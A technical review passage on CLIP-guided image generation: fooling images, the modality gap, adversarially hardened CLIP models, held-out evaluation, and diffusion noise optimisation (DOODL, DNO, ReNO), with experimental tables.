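Here g is the decoder that Stable Diffusion uses to turn its compressed grid into pixels. The search did not use the diffusion model itself. For a 336 × 336 pixel picture, the grid has 42 × 42 positions with four numbers each, so z has 7,056 numbers.

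A search with one caption can succeed by producing a picture of the thing described. In this search, a gain on nine of the ten titles does not help if the tenth stays low, and no ordinary picture except a collage is both *The Starry Night* and *Girl with a Pearl Earring*. The search therefore favours whatever raises CLIP's score for all ten titles together.

It used CMA-ES, a gradient-free algorithm that keeps a bell-shaped cloud of possible latents and moves it towards better ones. The cloud has a centre m, an overall step size σ, and a covariance matrix C, which describes the directions in which it is wide or narrow. As Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, explains, each round has five steps:

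1. Draw a set of candidates from the cloud, each one m + σ × (a random vector with covariance C).
2. Score the candidates and rank them.
3. Move m to a weighted average of roughly the best half, with more weight on the best.
4. Adjust C so that the cloud stretches along the directions of the successful steps.
5. Raise σ if recent moves of the centre point the same way, and lower it if they cancel out.

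The algorithm uses only the ranking. Cubing every score would change nothing.

A standard rule sets the number of candidates at 4 + 3 ln n for n numbers, which gives about 31 here. Freiberger and colleagues ran 18,000 rounds, so the program decoded and scored about 558,000 images. (The 2023 version used larger pictures, with 16,384 numbers to search.)

That is very few images for learning the matrix C, which has about 24.9 million distinct entries. Hansen recommends replacing roughly μ/n² of the matrix each round, where μ is about a quarter of the number of candidates. With n = 7,056, this is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, so 18,000 rounds would replace only 0.3% of the starting matrix. A second update, which follows the path of the centre, can adapt C faster when a single direction matters most. Even so, the search probably kept sampling from a nearly round cloud and made most of its progress by moving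 the centre and changing the step size.

### How high the scores went

The real artworks scored about 0.3 with their own titles. The evolved image scored between 0.32 and 0.38 with the ten titles, so CLIP would rank it above the real artwork for every title. Images made with gradients scored higher, at about 0.45 to 0.55. The best of these scored 0.54 to 0.55, but the program made them by changing the pixels directly instead of going through the decoder, so the difference doesn't show that gradients beat CMA-ES on the same search.

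The 2023 version has a fairer comparison. It used 25 randomly chosen ImageNet categories as targets instead of artworks, and both methods searched the decoder's input. Freiberger and colleagues compared each image's scores with those of real validation photographs from the same categories, each scored against its own label. The evolved image scored higher than 97.9% of the photographs, and the gradient image scored higher than 91.4%. Both runs took a little over seven hours, but the gradient search used 42 GiB of graphics memory and CMA-ES used only 25 GiB. The gradient search's settings may have hurt its result, because its learning rate was so low that 50,000 steps could change each number in the decoder's input by only about 2.5.

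The evolved image beat 1,224 of the 1,250 photographs (a revised figure of 97.92%). It also beat 74.02% of the photographs in categories it was not aimed at. Freiberger and colleagues suggest that many of these other labels are related in meaning to the 25 targets, since ImageNet has many kinds of animal and household object. That may be part of the reason, but there is a simpler explanation in the embeddings.

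### The modality gap

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, gave the name modality gap to the separation between the image and text regions of CLIP's embedding space. They measured it as the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding, each first scaled to length 1:

Δ = v̄ − t̄.

For 5,000 COCO photographs and captions, the length of Δ was 0.82. The photographs and captions also each occupy a narrow region. In CLIP's final layers, pairs of photographs had an average cosine of 0.47, and pairs of captions 0.51. A photograph and its own caption usually have a cosine of only about 0.3, so by this measure two unrelated captions are closer together than a photograph and its caption.

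An image embedding among the captions could therefore score far higher than any photograph, and with many captions at once. Suppose n captions all have cosine ρ with one another. The best direction for the image embedding is that of the captions' average, and its cosine with every one of them is

√((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n).

With ρ = 0.5, this is 0.74 for 10 captions and 0.71 for 1,000. The calculation assumes that some image has exactly this embedding, which may not be true. But it shows that 0.3 is far below the geometric limit, and that adding captions lowers the value only slightly once the image has moved in their general direction.

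Freiberger and colleagues argue that images unlike any photograph might match captions better than real pictures do, because even good matches between real pictures and captions seem to score no higher than about 0.30 to 0.35. The low scores alone don't prove that such images exist, since an encoder could in principle place every possible input in the image region, but the search found some.

Two of their other results fit the geometry. Decoded random noise scored 0.13 to 0.20 with the artwork titles, usually more than a real artwork scored with the wrong title. They also used gradients to make ten images for each number of target categories, from 25 to 1,000. Scores fell gradually as the number rose, and even the images aimed at all 1,000 categories scored about as well as most real photographs, or better. The 74.02% also makes sense if much of the image's gain comes from moving towards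 captions in general.

In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) averaged the embeddings of 100 captions and altered an ordinary image to bring its embedding close to that average, changing each pixel value by at most 16 of the 255 brightness levels. One such image ranked first out of about 5,000 for more than 21,000 of 25,000 COCO captions, while no unaltered image ranked first for more than 102. The altered images had an average cosine similarity of 0.392 with the captions, higher than unaltered images had with their own captions. So an image can still look much like a photograph to a person when its CLIP embedding is unlike that of any photograph.

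Searches with a single caption may gain part of their score in the same way. That part would not raise R-precision, even if the guiding scorer did the ranking, because only one title can rank first for an image that scores 0.32 to 0.38 with all ten.

### What causes the gap

Liang and colleagues traced the gap to two causes. First, an untrained network already maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, and networks with different random weights have different cones. Second, contrastive training keeps the cones apart. In a model trained from an ordinary start, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30. They trained another model after rotating its text embeddings to reduce the gap to 0.04, and the gap grew to 0.75.

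The large factor that multiplies CLIP's cosines seems to affect the gap between its image and caption embeddings. At the factor's final value of 100, moving the two groups of embeddings together made the training loss worse. With a much smaller factor, further training shrank or closed the gap. In a small simulation, moving the groups together worsened the loss only when some images were closer to the wrong caption than to the right one.

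Researchers still disagree about what causes the modality gap. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) still finds a gap after removing the suspected causes in an idealised experiment, and attributes it to contrastive training itself. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) also finds that a gap appears when training starts without one, and that a few coordinates of the embedding account for most of it. According to *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026), nobody had a mechanistic account of how the gap arises as of July 2026. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) reports that the gap mostly shrinks as either encoder grows. Larger models might therefore be harder to fool in this way, but those measurements don't show whether they are.

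### Shifting the embeddings

If the gap makes the fooling possible, narrowing it should help. Freiberger and colleagues used a method from Liang and colleagues, which moves every image embedding and every text embedding towards each other:

v′ = v − λΔ and t′ = t + λΔ.

They set λ = 0.25, which halves the distance between the two averages, to keep as much of the model's accuracy as possible. The table gives the percentage of real photographs that each image outscored. The gradient rows come from the 2023 version.

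| Search method | Model the search used | Tested on plain CLIP | Tested on shifted CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | Plain | 97.9 | 1.3 |
| Gradients | Plain | 91.4 | 3.0 |
| CMA-ES | Shifted | 48.5 | 38.6 |
| Gradients | Shifted | 47.9 | 34.3 |

The shift nearly disabled the existing image, cutting 97.92% to 1.28%. Multiplying out the new dot product shows why:

v′ · t′ = v · t + λ(v · Δ) − λ(t · Δ) − λ²‖Δ‖².

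For a given caption, the last two terms are the same for every image. The second term is larger the further an embedding lies on the image side of the gap. It therefore favours real photographs, which lie on that side, over the evolved image, which has presumably moved towards the captions. Dividing by the lengths to get the cosine favours the photographs further, because the shift shortens their embeddings more. In effect, the repair adds a simple test of whether an embedding resembles that of a photograph.

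A new CMA-ES search, run against the shifted model, produced an image that outscored 38.64% of the photographs. Freiberger and colleagues count the fall from 97.92% as an effective defence, but the repaired model is still easy to fool. A typical photograph, by definition, outscores about half of the others in its category, and the meaningless image's score across 25 categories at once is not very far below that.

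They had also tried retraining CLIP to assign noise and fooling images to a special label. They ran one round of CMA-ES at every training step, so the fooling image kept adapting to the model. Retraining lowered the old image's score, but a new search produced another image that scored about as well as the average real photograph. This retraining method differs from the adversarial training used for the CLIP models in later searches.

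The shift's result supports a link between the gap and this kind of fooling, but doesn't show that a model without a gap would be safe. By 2015, unrecognisable images had already fooled ordinary classifiers, which have no text encoder and so no such gap. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) finds that the difference in averages explains most of the gap but not the whole mismatch between images and texts, which may help explain why the repair is partial.

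*Cross-Modal Redundancy* and *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) also both report that narrowing the gap after training has tended to make CLIP worse at its ordinary tasks. Liang and colleagues did not take a position on whether the gap should be removed, but they found that widening it from 0.82 to 0.97 made CLIP apply offensive labels to photographs of people slightly less often, with almost no loss of accuracy.

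### Separate images for separate models

In the revised paper, Freiberger and colleagues also fool three other models: a ResNet version of CLIP; BLIP, the image-text model that ImageReward builds on; and SigLIP. The weakness is therefore not limited to one Vision Transformer. But they made a new image for each model and never tested one model's image on another, so the experiments don't show whether a single image would fool several models, which is the kind of transfer that matters for judging a search.

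Some evidence suggests the evolved image would transfer poorly to other models. In the 2023 version, blurring any 75 × 75 pixel square of it lowered its score with the artwork titles by 0.1 to 0.15, which put it below the real paintings. Real artworks lost less, and the loss depended on which part was blurred. A pattern that works only when the whole picture is intact may well depend on details of one model. The revised version found the evolved image less sensitive to blurring than the gradient images, so it might transfer somewhat better than they do. When Zhang and colleagues assume the target model is unknown, they optimise one image against several known models to improve its chances, which suggests that an image made for a single model is less reliable on others.

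Freiberger and colleagues relied on their own judgement, not outside raters, when they called the images unrecognisable to humans. The description is easy to believe for the evolved images, which have a grainy, high-contrast pattern, and for one type of gradient image that looks like noise. It doesn't fit another type of gradient image, which resembles a natural picture with visible flaws. Nobody tested whether people could match the grainy or noise-like images to any of their captions even slightly better than chance.

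### Why this decoder did not give pictures

CLIP-GLaSS also searched with scores alone, and BigGAN gave it recognisable pictures. The lack of gradients therefore can't explain why CMA-ES found only patterns.

BigGAN produces a dog or a boat even from random input, whereas Stable Diffusion's decoder learned to restore pictures that an encoder had compressed. According to *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), the compression is mild, the reconstructions are very good, and training pulls the latents only slightly towards a normal distribution. The decoder therefore has to reproduce almost any arrangement of detail it receives. This search left out the diffusion model, which normally arranges the latent grid into a scene. CMA-ES started from a random grid, which decodes to noise, and only CLIP's scores could move it towards a picture.

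The decoder can't be the whole explanation. It is closely related to a VQGAN, and VQGAN-CLIP started from random pixels and still produced pictures that people rated highly. VQGAN-CLIP used a single prompt, scored distorted copies of the picture, and penalized large values in the latent. The CMA-ES search used ten or more captions, with no distorted copies and no penalty. A pattern whose score drops by 0.1 when a small square is blurred would probably do badly if the search averaged its score over crops, so the lack of distorted copies may matter as much as the decoder.

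The ten titles may matter too, since even BigGAN cannot produce a picture that fits all of them. Running CMA-ES on this decoder with one caption, with and without distorted copies, would show how much each difference contributes.

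## Search with no image generator, and with a hardened CLIP

A CLIP-guided search can also change pixels directly, without an image generator. Anything people recognise in the result then comes from CLIP or from limits built into the search. Other experiments keep the same search but score images with a hardened CLIP, which has had extra training to resist adversarial changes.

### Changing the pixels directly

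Without a generator, the search changes the picture's 150,528 pixel values directly. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, ran this search on an ordinary OpenCLIP model. They started from a grey image with faint noise and took 500 gradient steps to bring its embedding close to that of a prompt. The limit on total change left plenty of room for a picture, since a typical pixel value could move by about 0.26 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), but the results were mostly noise.

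The noise comes from CLIP's gradient. In *CLIPAG*, Ganz and Elad (2023) plotted that gradient for photographs and cartoons and found a pattern with no visible relation to the text. The pattern also showed the outlines of the square patches that a Vision Transformer works on. A pixel search adds up hundreds of these patterns, with no generator to smooth them.

### Training CLIP against adversarial changes

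Croce and colleagues then repeated the search with hardened CLIP models. They used two existing training methods, FARE and TeCoA. FARE starts with a copy φ of CLIP's image encoder φ₀. For each training picture x, it looks for the change δ, of at most 4/255 per pixel value, that makes

‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖²

as large as possible. It then adjusts the weights of φ to make this distance smaller. The copy learns to give an attacked picture the embedding that the original encoder gave the clean one, so it still works with CLIP's text encoder. TeCoA instead trains the encoder to match attacked ImageNet photographs with their category names. Both methods made two passes over ImageNet.

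This training should also change what a search finds. Thousands of faint changes no longer add up to a large gain in the score, so a search can raise it substantially only by making changes that people can see.

With the hardened models, the same search from a grey image produced clearly recognisable features of the prompts, including famous paintings and public figures. Only the scorer had changed, so the search does not need a generator to produce recognisable content.

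These results are example pictures, but Croce and colleagues measured performance on a related task. They took the embeddings of 100 COCO photographs and searched for pixels that would reproduce each embedding. They then measured how similar each reconstruction was to the original photograph using several models, including DINO, which was trained on images without any text. The table gives the average cosine similarity.

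| Model that guided the search | Judged by ordinary CLIP | Judged by FARE CLIP | Judged by DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| FARE CLIP | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| TeCoA CLIP | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| DINO | 0.26 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Each ordinary or FARE-hardened guide gave its own reconstructions a nearly perfect score, so that score doesn't distinguish good reconstructions from bad ones, whereas DINO's scores clearly do. DINO is also easy to fool when used as a guide, which suggests the weakness does not depend on learning from captions. Reconstructing a photograph is easier than drawing from text, though. Croce and colleagues got less realistic pictures from prompts and suspect the modality gap is the cause.

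Hardening also brought CLIP closer to human judgements of similarity. In the NIGHTS dataset, people chose which of two pictures looked more like a third. An ordinary CLIP with a convolutional design (ConvNeXt) agreed with them 87.2% of the time, the version hardened with FARE 90.6%, and the version hardened with TeCoA 92.3%. The hardened models did worse at ordinary image classification. NIGHTS involves no text, so these results don't show that hardened models are better at judging how well an image matches a prompt.

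The protection also depends on the attacks used in training. According to *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026), attacks on the plain CLIP score are less effective under richer measures of how well image and text match, and training on these attacks leaves the encoder less robust than it could be. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) also hardens the text encoder and reports that recognisable inputs are easier to reconstruct from the resulting models' embeddings.

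### CLIPAG with and without a generator

Ganz and Elad hardened CLIP for image search two years before Croce and colleagues' paper. They attacked captioned pictures to make CLIP match them less closely with their captions, then trained the image encoder to restore the match. They kept the attacks very small, averaging about 1/255 per pixel value, because they wanted more meaningful gradients without losing much of what CLIP had learned.

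They tested the new model, CLIPAG, in CLIPDraw, which adjusts curves instead of pixels. For 100 prompts written by ChatGPT, they ran the search with each model as the guide, with and without averaging the score over altered copies of the drawing. They then used two larger OpenCLIP models to compute R-precision, with the other 99 prompts as distractors.

| Guiding scorer | Altered copies | R-precision, ConvNeXt (%) | R-precision, ViT-H/14 (%) |
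|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | No | 2 | 1 |
| CLIPAG | No | 19 | 32 |
| Ordinary CLIP | Yes | 31 | 70 |
| CLIPAG | Yes | 52 | 72 |

Drawings guided by ordinary CLIP without altered copies did about as well as chance, even though curves cannot produce arbitrary pixel noise. Averaging over altered copies helped more than hardening CLIP did. When the search already used copies, hardening added 21 points on one held-out scorer and 2 on the other. The 2-point gain is well within sampling error for 100 drawings.

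The comparison may also favour CLIPAG because it started from OpenCLIP weights trained on LAION-2B, and both held-out scorers were trained on LAION data too. The ordinary guide in CLIPDraw was probably OpenAI's model, so the two guides may have differed in their original training data as well as in the hardening.

For a direct test of the generator's contribution, Ganz and Elad compared VQGAN-CLIP with a pixel search on 100 COCO captions. The pixel search started from blurry blobs, which the program drew from a simple statistical model of tiny photographs, and then took 1,000 steps with random crops and altered copies. The held-out ViT-H/14 gave these average cosines, multiplied by 100:

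- VQGAN with ordinary CLIP: 33.4
- VQGAN with CLIPAG: 34.3
- Pixels with CLIPAG: 36.8

Removing the VQGAN raised the held-out score more than hardening CLIP did. But the pixel search also used different starting pictures and settings, and the held-out scorer is another CLIP model. The pixel search matched the captions well by CLIP's standards, but its pictures were much less like photographs than those of trained generators. On a larger set of 30,000 pictures, it had an FID of 42.3, compared with 27.5 for DALL-E and 12.2 for GLIDE. Ganz and Elad attribute the poor FID partly to CLIPAG's tendency to produce colourful, cartoonish pictures.

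Hardening did not remove the written-word shortcut. For a caption about a fiesta, the search produced something like the word "fiesta" in the picture, and other pictures contained "town" and "tower". Training CLIP against faint changes does not train it to ignore letters, because letters are large, visible shapes.

### Getting pictures out of ordinary CLIP

Ordinary CLIP can also guide a pixel search to recognisable pictures if the program averages over enough altered copies of the image. Croce and colleagues got interpretable pictures this way after 1,000 steps, using 32 copies at a time, altered in much the same ways as in FuseDream's AugCLIP. The hardened models still gave better pictures, with much less high-frequency noise, although the researchers judged this by eye. Ordinary CLIP therefore contains much of the information needed for a picture, but a search on a single copy doesn't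 recover it.

Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues also got recognisable pictures from ordinary CLIP in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024). They averaged over tilted, recoloured and noisy copies of the picture, and penalised differences between neighbouring pixels. They started with a 64 × 64 picture and enlarged it to 128 and then 224 pixels, so the search settled the broad shapes before it could add fine detail.

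They classified some of the results with a second CLIP model. It labelled 98 of 100 pictures for "A successful student in university" as a man. When the prompt gave the student's gender, its label matched the prompt more than 99% of the time. This test is much easier than R-precision because it has only two possible answers. The search used no image generator, so the bias towards men must come from the CLIP model that guided it.

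The search raised the picture's match with the prompt, but left the picture's embedding much closer to unrelated words. The words closest to the embedding of the prompt "A beautiful landscape" were ones such as "scenic" and "mountains", while those closest to the embedding of the finished picture were mostly insults and obscenities. A safety filter also flagged the pictures from three separate runs as sexual or otherwise unsafe.

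### Every resolution at once

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, search all resolutions together instead of moving from coarse to fine. They write the picture as

I = ½ + ½ tanh(Σ P_r),

where each P_r is a small picture of r × r pixels, enlarged to full size before the sum. The resolutions run from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224, and tanh keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1. The search adjusts all the P_r together.

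This formula still allows every possible picture, including noise, because the 224 × 224 part can produce any of them alone, but it changes the direction of the search. Suppose for simplicity that each value in the 7 × 7 part fills a block of 32 × 32 pixels. The derivative for that value is then the sum of 1,024 pixel derivatives (leaving out the effect of tanh). If those derivatives are all the same size, their sum is 1,024 times as large as one of them when their signs agree, but only about 32 times as large when their signs are random. The search therefore moves the picture much further towards a broad change that helps everywhere in the block than towards an equally strong pattern of fine noise.

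The program takes 100 steps and averages over 32 shifted and noisy copies of the image at each step. It also averages the gradients of three ViT-B/32 CLIP models, one from OpenAI and two from OpenCLIP. Fort and Whitaker found that combining models improved the pictures only marginally and that one was enough. However, some CLIP models worked particularly badly for no obvious reason, so the choice of scorer evidently matters even when the rest of the search stays the same.

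In one set of example pictures, optimising raw pixels without any of these parts gave noise. Adding altered copies and several CLIP models gave some structure but no coherent picture, and adding the different resolutions gave a natural-looking one. Croce and colleagues got interpretable pictures with altered copies alone, but they used ten times as many steps and different alterations.

Besides examples, Fort and Whitaker's main evidence is a measurement of detail at different scales. In natural photographs, the power at spatial frequency f falls roughly as 1/f², and they found the same in a generated picture. This rules out a picture made mostly of white noise, which has equal power at all frequencies. But a random pattern of soft clouds can have the same spectrum, and the sum over resolutions already favours coarse detail. The measurement doesn't test whether the picture matches its prompt,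 and Fort and Whitaker report no held-out scores or human ratings.

Their pictures also depend on extra prompts. To keep the pictures from spelling out the subject, they subtracted 0.3 or 0.6 times the match with "Optical Character Recognition", much like CLIPDraw's negative prompt. They also subtracted the match with "multiple exposure" to avoid overlapping images.

### A held-out test with 3D scenes

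Jain, Mildenhall and colleagues planned their evaluation around held-out scorers in *Zero-Shot Text-Guided Object Generation with Dream Fields* (2021). Dream Fields searches for a 3D scene instead of a flat picture. A small neural network gives the colour and density at each point in space, and a renderer turns the scene into a picture from any camera position. The network starts untrained. At each of 10,000 steps, the program renders the scene from a random direction and adjusts the network to raise the CLIP score.

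Requiring a scene to look right from every side did not by itself prevent adversarial results. Without further limits, the search filled the space in front of the camera with semi-transparent floating matter that scored well with CLIP but did not satisfy people.

The researchers therefore added limits. They encouraged mostly empty scenes, rendered the object against random backgrounds, confined it to a cube and changed the network's design. To measure the effect, they made two scenes for each of 153 COCO captions, with CLIP ViT-B/16 as the guide, and computed R-precision with two other models: CLIP ViT-B/32 and LiT, which learned in the same way as CLIP but from 3.6 billion other captioned images. The limits raised R-precision from 31.4% to 65.4% with CLIP ViT-B/32 and from 10.8% to 38.9% with LiT. CLIP ViT-B/16 guided the search both with and without the limits, so the whole improvement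 came from restricting what the search could easily produce.

They also used each of the three models to guide the search, and scored the scenes from a higher camera angle than the one used in the search. The table gives R-precision in percent.

| Guiding scorer | CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-B/16 | LiT ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (real photographs) | 77.1 | 79.1 | 75.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 86.6 | 74.2 | 42.8 |
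| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 59.8 | 93.5 | 35.6 |
| LiT ViT-B/32 | 59.5 | 66.7 | 88.9 |

The scenes always had a higher R-precision than real photographs when scored by the model that guided their creation, and a lower one when scored by a held-out model. Scenes guided by ViT-B/16 had an R-precision of 93.5% with that model, 59.8% with the other CLIP model and 35.6% with LiT. Jain and colleagues interpreted the high scores from the guiding models as overfitting, which the new camera angle did not prevent.

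The two CLIP models learned from the same data, which may explain why each rates the other's scenes so much higher than LiT does. LiT may also score computer-rendered objects lower in general, since it does about as well as CLIP on real photographs. Either way, a test with only a second CLIP would have made the transfer look much better.

Even the held-out scores don't fully measure quality. CLIP ViT-B/32 produced the scenes with the best held-out scores, but Jain and colleagues found its objects too smooth and simple, and thought LiT gave the most detailed shapes and textures. They did not ask outside raters, and they had tuned the program by eye on some of the same captions.

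### Human ratings of a hardened guide

The human evidence for hardening comes from a study of classifiers rather than CLIP. In *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, Kawar, Ganz and Elad guided the same diffusion model with an ordinary ImageNet classifier and a hardened one. Both classifiers were trained on noisy pictures, so the study tests what hardening adds to the protection from that training. For each of 200 categories, they made one picture with each classifier, using the same random seed. Raters saw the category name and chose the picture that was more realistic and better matched the description, or said that the two were the same.

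Each of the 200 pairs received about 25 answers, for a total of 5,018. Most raters who chose a side preferred the hardened classifier's picture in 61.5% of pairs and the ordinary one's in 31.5%, and the other 7% were ties. Such a large difference over 200 pairs is very unlikely to be chance. But the preference within each pair was often weak. Of the individual answers, 40.4% favoured the hardened classifier and 32.4% the ordinary one. Kawar and colleagues also counted the pairs where more than 70% of those who chose a side agreed. The hardened classifier won 35% of all pairs by that margin, and the ordinary one won 13.5%.

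The two guides also ran at different strengths, each at the scale that had worked best for it (1 for the hardened classifier and 0.5 for the ordinary one). The hardened guide's pictures were more realistic by an automatic measure called precision (0.82 against 0.78) but less varied by another called recall (0.56 against 0.59). Stronger guidance commonly has the same effect, so the difference in scale may explain part of the raters' preference. The diffusion model was also given the requested category directly, whereas a pixel search relies on the scorer for everything the picture shows. Hardening could therefore matter more in a CLIP search than it did here, but neither Ganz and Elad nor Croce and colleagues had human raters judge their pictures.

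## Optimising a diffusion model's starting noise by gradient

A program can search a diffusion model's starting noise z much as Big Sleep searched BigGAN's latent. It keeps the prompt fixed and scores the finished picture after each change to z. Some searches use the scorer's gradient, and others, such as the one in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Evolutionary Algorithms* (2025), do not. The methods in this section leave the generator's weights unchanged.

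### From the finished picture back to the noise

The score depends on the noise through every denoising step. Number the steps from T down to 1, and let J_t be the matrix of derivatives of step t's output with respect to its input. The gradient of the score r with respect to the noise is then

∇_z r = J_Tᵀ … J₂ᵀ J₁ᵀ ∇_x r,

where ∇_x r is the gradient with respect to the finished picture. The program works from right to left. It starts with the direction in which the picture should change, uses the last step's derivatives to find how that step's input should change, and continues until it reaches z.

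This requires the values inside the network at every step. Wallace, Gokul and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance*, estimate that storing them for 50 steps takes nearly a terabyte of memory. One remedy, gradient checkpointing, stores only some intermediate results and recalculates the rest, which takes longer. Wallace and colleagues' method, DOODL, uses a reversible form of diffusion instead. It keeps two copies of the noisy picture, x and y, and updates each with the help of the other:

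x′ = ax + bΘ(y), then y′ = ay + bΘ(x′).

Θ is the network's noise prediction, and a and b are known numbers for each step. Given x′ and y′, the program can compute Θ(x′), solve the second equation for y, and then solve the first for x. It can therefore reconstruct each earlier state when it needs it. (Each step also mixes the two copies to keep them close together, and this too is reversible.)

A long chain of steps can also distort the gradient. Over 50 steps, a gradient that grew 10% longer at each step would end up 117 times as long, while one that shrank by 10% at each step would keep only 0.5% of its length.

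One-step generators avoid both problems. They are trained to reproduce in one step what a diffusion model does in many, so the gradient has to pass through only one step. *ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) used such generators and compared its time and memory use with DOODL's. DOODL took 24 seconds per update and 20 minutes per picture, and used 40 GB of graphics memory. With the same CLIP objective, ReNO took 0.2 seconds per update and 10 seconds per picture, and used 10 GB.

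### One CLIP to guide and another to judge

DOODL reduces the angle between CLIP's embeddings of the picture and the prompt, averaged over 16 random crops. The guiding CLIP was trained on LAION data, and the held-out scorer was OpenAI's CLIP. Wallace and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and two groups of difficult prompts, with nine random starts per prompt. They compared DOODL with a kind of CLIP guidance that needs less computation because it estimates the finished picture from each noisy one in a single step.

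DOODL's held-out CLIP score was 3.1% higher than the less compute-intensive method's on one group of prompts and 2.6% higher on the other. If the cosine similarities were near 0.3, the difference was about 0.01. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the two CLIP models' training data overlap but consider the models independent enough for this test. That judgement is generous, because OpenAI's CLIP also helped select the LAION data.

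The human results are more convincing. Five labellers compared pairs of images and judged whether one fitted the prompt better, both fitted it, or neither did. On the second group of prompts, which came from Reddit users, DOODL's success rate was 11.3% higher than plain Stable Diffusion's and 6% higher than that of the guidance method that uses less compute.

A separate test used the LAION aesthetic predictor as the guide. Ten labellers judged 128 pairs, made from 8 prompts and 16 random starts. DOODL's picture beat the original in 58% of pairs and lost in 31%. Against the guidance method that needs less compute, it won 48% and lost 45%, so neither was clearly better. Wallace and colleagues note that DOODL was more likely to warp the picture's content, so a more accurate gradient did not necessarily produce a better picture.

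### Noise the generator never saw

A diffusion model learns to remove Gaussian noise from pictures, but a gradient search can move the starting noise to values that a Gaussian would almost never produce. The model's output may then be poor, as StyleGAN's was when its latents drifted out of range.

The length of the noise is the simplest thing to check. A vector of n independent standard normal numbers has a length close to √n. For a 512 × 512 picture in Stable Diffusion, n is 16,384, so the length is nearly always within 2 of 128. DOODL rescales the noise to its original length after every update. ReNO instead adds the term

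K(z) = (n − 1) log ‖z‖ − ‖z‖²/2,

which is highest when the length is √(n − 1).

A penalty on length doesn't depend on patterns in the noise. The gradient of K always points along the noise vector z, so it can change the vector's length but not its direction. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, drew a quarter of the numbers and filled the vector with four copies of them. The result had about the right length, but Stable Diffusion turned it into a poor picture.

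Their method, direct noise optimisation (DNO), checks more than length. It divides z into m short vectors of k numbers each, usually pairs, and computes two quantities:

- M₁ is the length of the average of these short vectors, which should be near zero.
- M₂ is the distance between their covariance matrix and the identity matrix. It is large when the numbers vary too much or too little, or when the two numbers in a pair tend to rise and fall together.

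Known inequalities limit how likely Gaussian noise is to produce values this large. For M₁ the limit is

p₁ = min(1, 2 exp(−mM₁² / 2k)),

and a similar formula gives p₂ for M₂. (The paper prints a maximum where the minimum should be, which would make every limit at least 1.) Suppose a search adds 0.05 to each of the 16,384 numbers. The length rises only from about 128 to 128.16, well within its normal variation. But M₁ becomes about 0.07, and p₁ falls below 0.0001.

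Shuffling Gaussian noise does not change its distribution, so Tang and colleagues repeat the check on 100 random rearrangements, which makes it harder for a pattern to escape. The search then maximises

r(g(z)) + γ × E[log p₁ + log p₂],

where E is the average over rearrangements and γ sets the strength of the penalty. With k = 1 the check covers only the mean and variance of the individual numbers, and it protected the pictures less well than k = 2 or k = 10 did.

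DNO also searches more numbers than DOODL. Its version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 adds fresh noise at each of 50 steps, and the search adjusts all of it, about 820,000 numbers. Adjusting more numbers makes the score rise faster.

Tang and colleagues' first experiment used CLIP to score the images but not to guide the search. They asked for black animals while maximising brightness, and for white animals while maximising darkness. Without the penalty, a black duck had turned white after 50 updates. With the penalty, the search was slightly slower, but the CLIP score and a second text-matching score stayed higher.

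They then used the aesthetic predictor, HPSv2 and PickScore as guides in separate runs. The aesthetic score rose from 5.37 to 8.59, HPSv2 from 0.278 to 0.324, and PickScore from 21.1 to 25.1. When the aesthetic predictor was the guide, the other two scores fell during the search. The penalty prevented this, but if the pictures had improved as much as the aesthetic score's rise of more than three points suggests, the other two scores should have clearly risen too. They did not run a human study.

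Tang and colleagues point out that a search can also exploit a fault in the scorer while the picture stays within the generator's normal range. The penalty does not address this. One example is FuseDream's BigGAN picture of a dog that scored as a cat. Checking the latent would probably not have caught it.

### CLIP alone, one preference model, or all four

ReNO maximises a weighted sum of scores from CLIP, HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward, plus the length term K. It makes 50 updates and keeps the picture with the highest total score. Eyring and colleagues kept the number of updates small to avoid reaching the true maximum, where they expected adversarial pictures.

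They also ran the search with each scorer alone on SD-Turbo, a one-step generator. The first three columns below come from T2I-CompBench, which tests whether the right objects have the requested colours, shapes and textures. The last is the LAION aesthetic score.

| Guiding scorer | Colour | Shape | Texture | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.551 | 0.445 | 0.569 | 5.647 |
| CLIP | 0.663 | 0.550 | 0.662 | 5.475 |
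| HPSv2 | 0.644 | 0.545 | 0.686 | 5.752 |
| PickScore | 0.634 | 0.507 | 0.624 | 5.711 |
| ImageReward | 0.772 | 0.610 | 0.733 | 5.611 |
| All four | 0.783 | 0.624 | 0.747 | 5.704 |

Optimising with CLIP alone improved the match with the prompt about half as much as using all four scorers together, but it lowered the aesthetic score. ImageReward alone achieved 92% to 95% of the combined scorers' improvement in matching and lowered the aesthetic score slightly. Adding the other three scorers mainly served to reverse that loss.

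ImageReward has an advantage in this test because it is built on BLIP, and T2I-CompBench scores these three categories with a question-answering version of BLIP. Eyring and colleagues nevertheless describe the benchmark's methods as unrelated to the preference models.

A comparison with DOODL on the first 50 prompts in each category shows how the CLIP score can be misleading. Arrows separate the values before and after the search, and the matching scores are percentages.

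| Search | CLIP score | Colour | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
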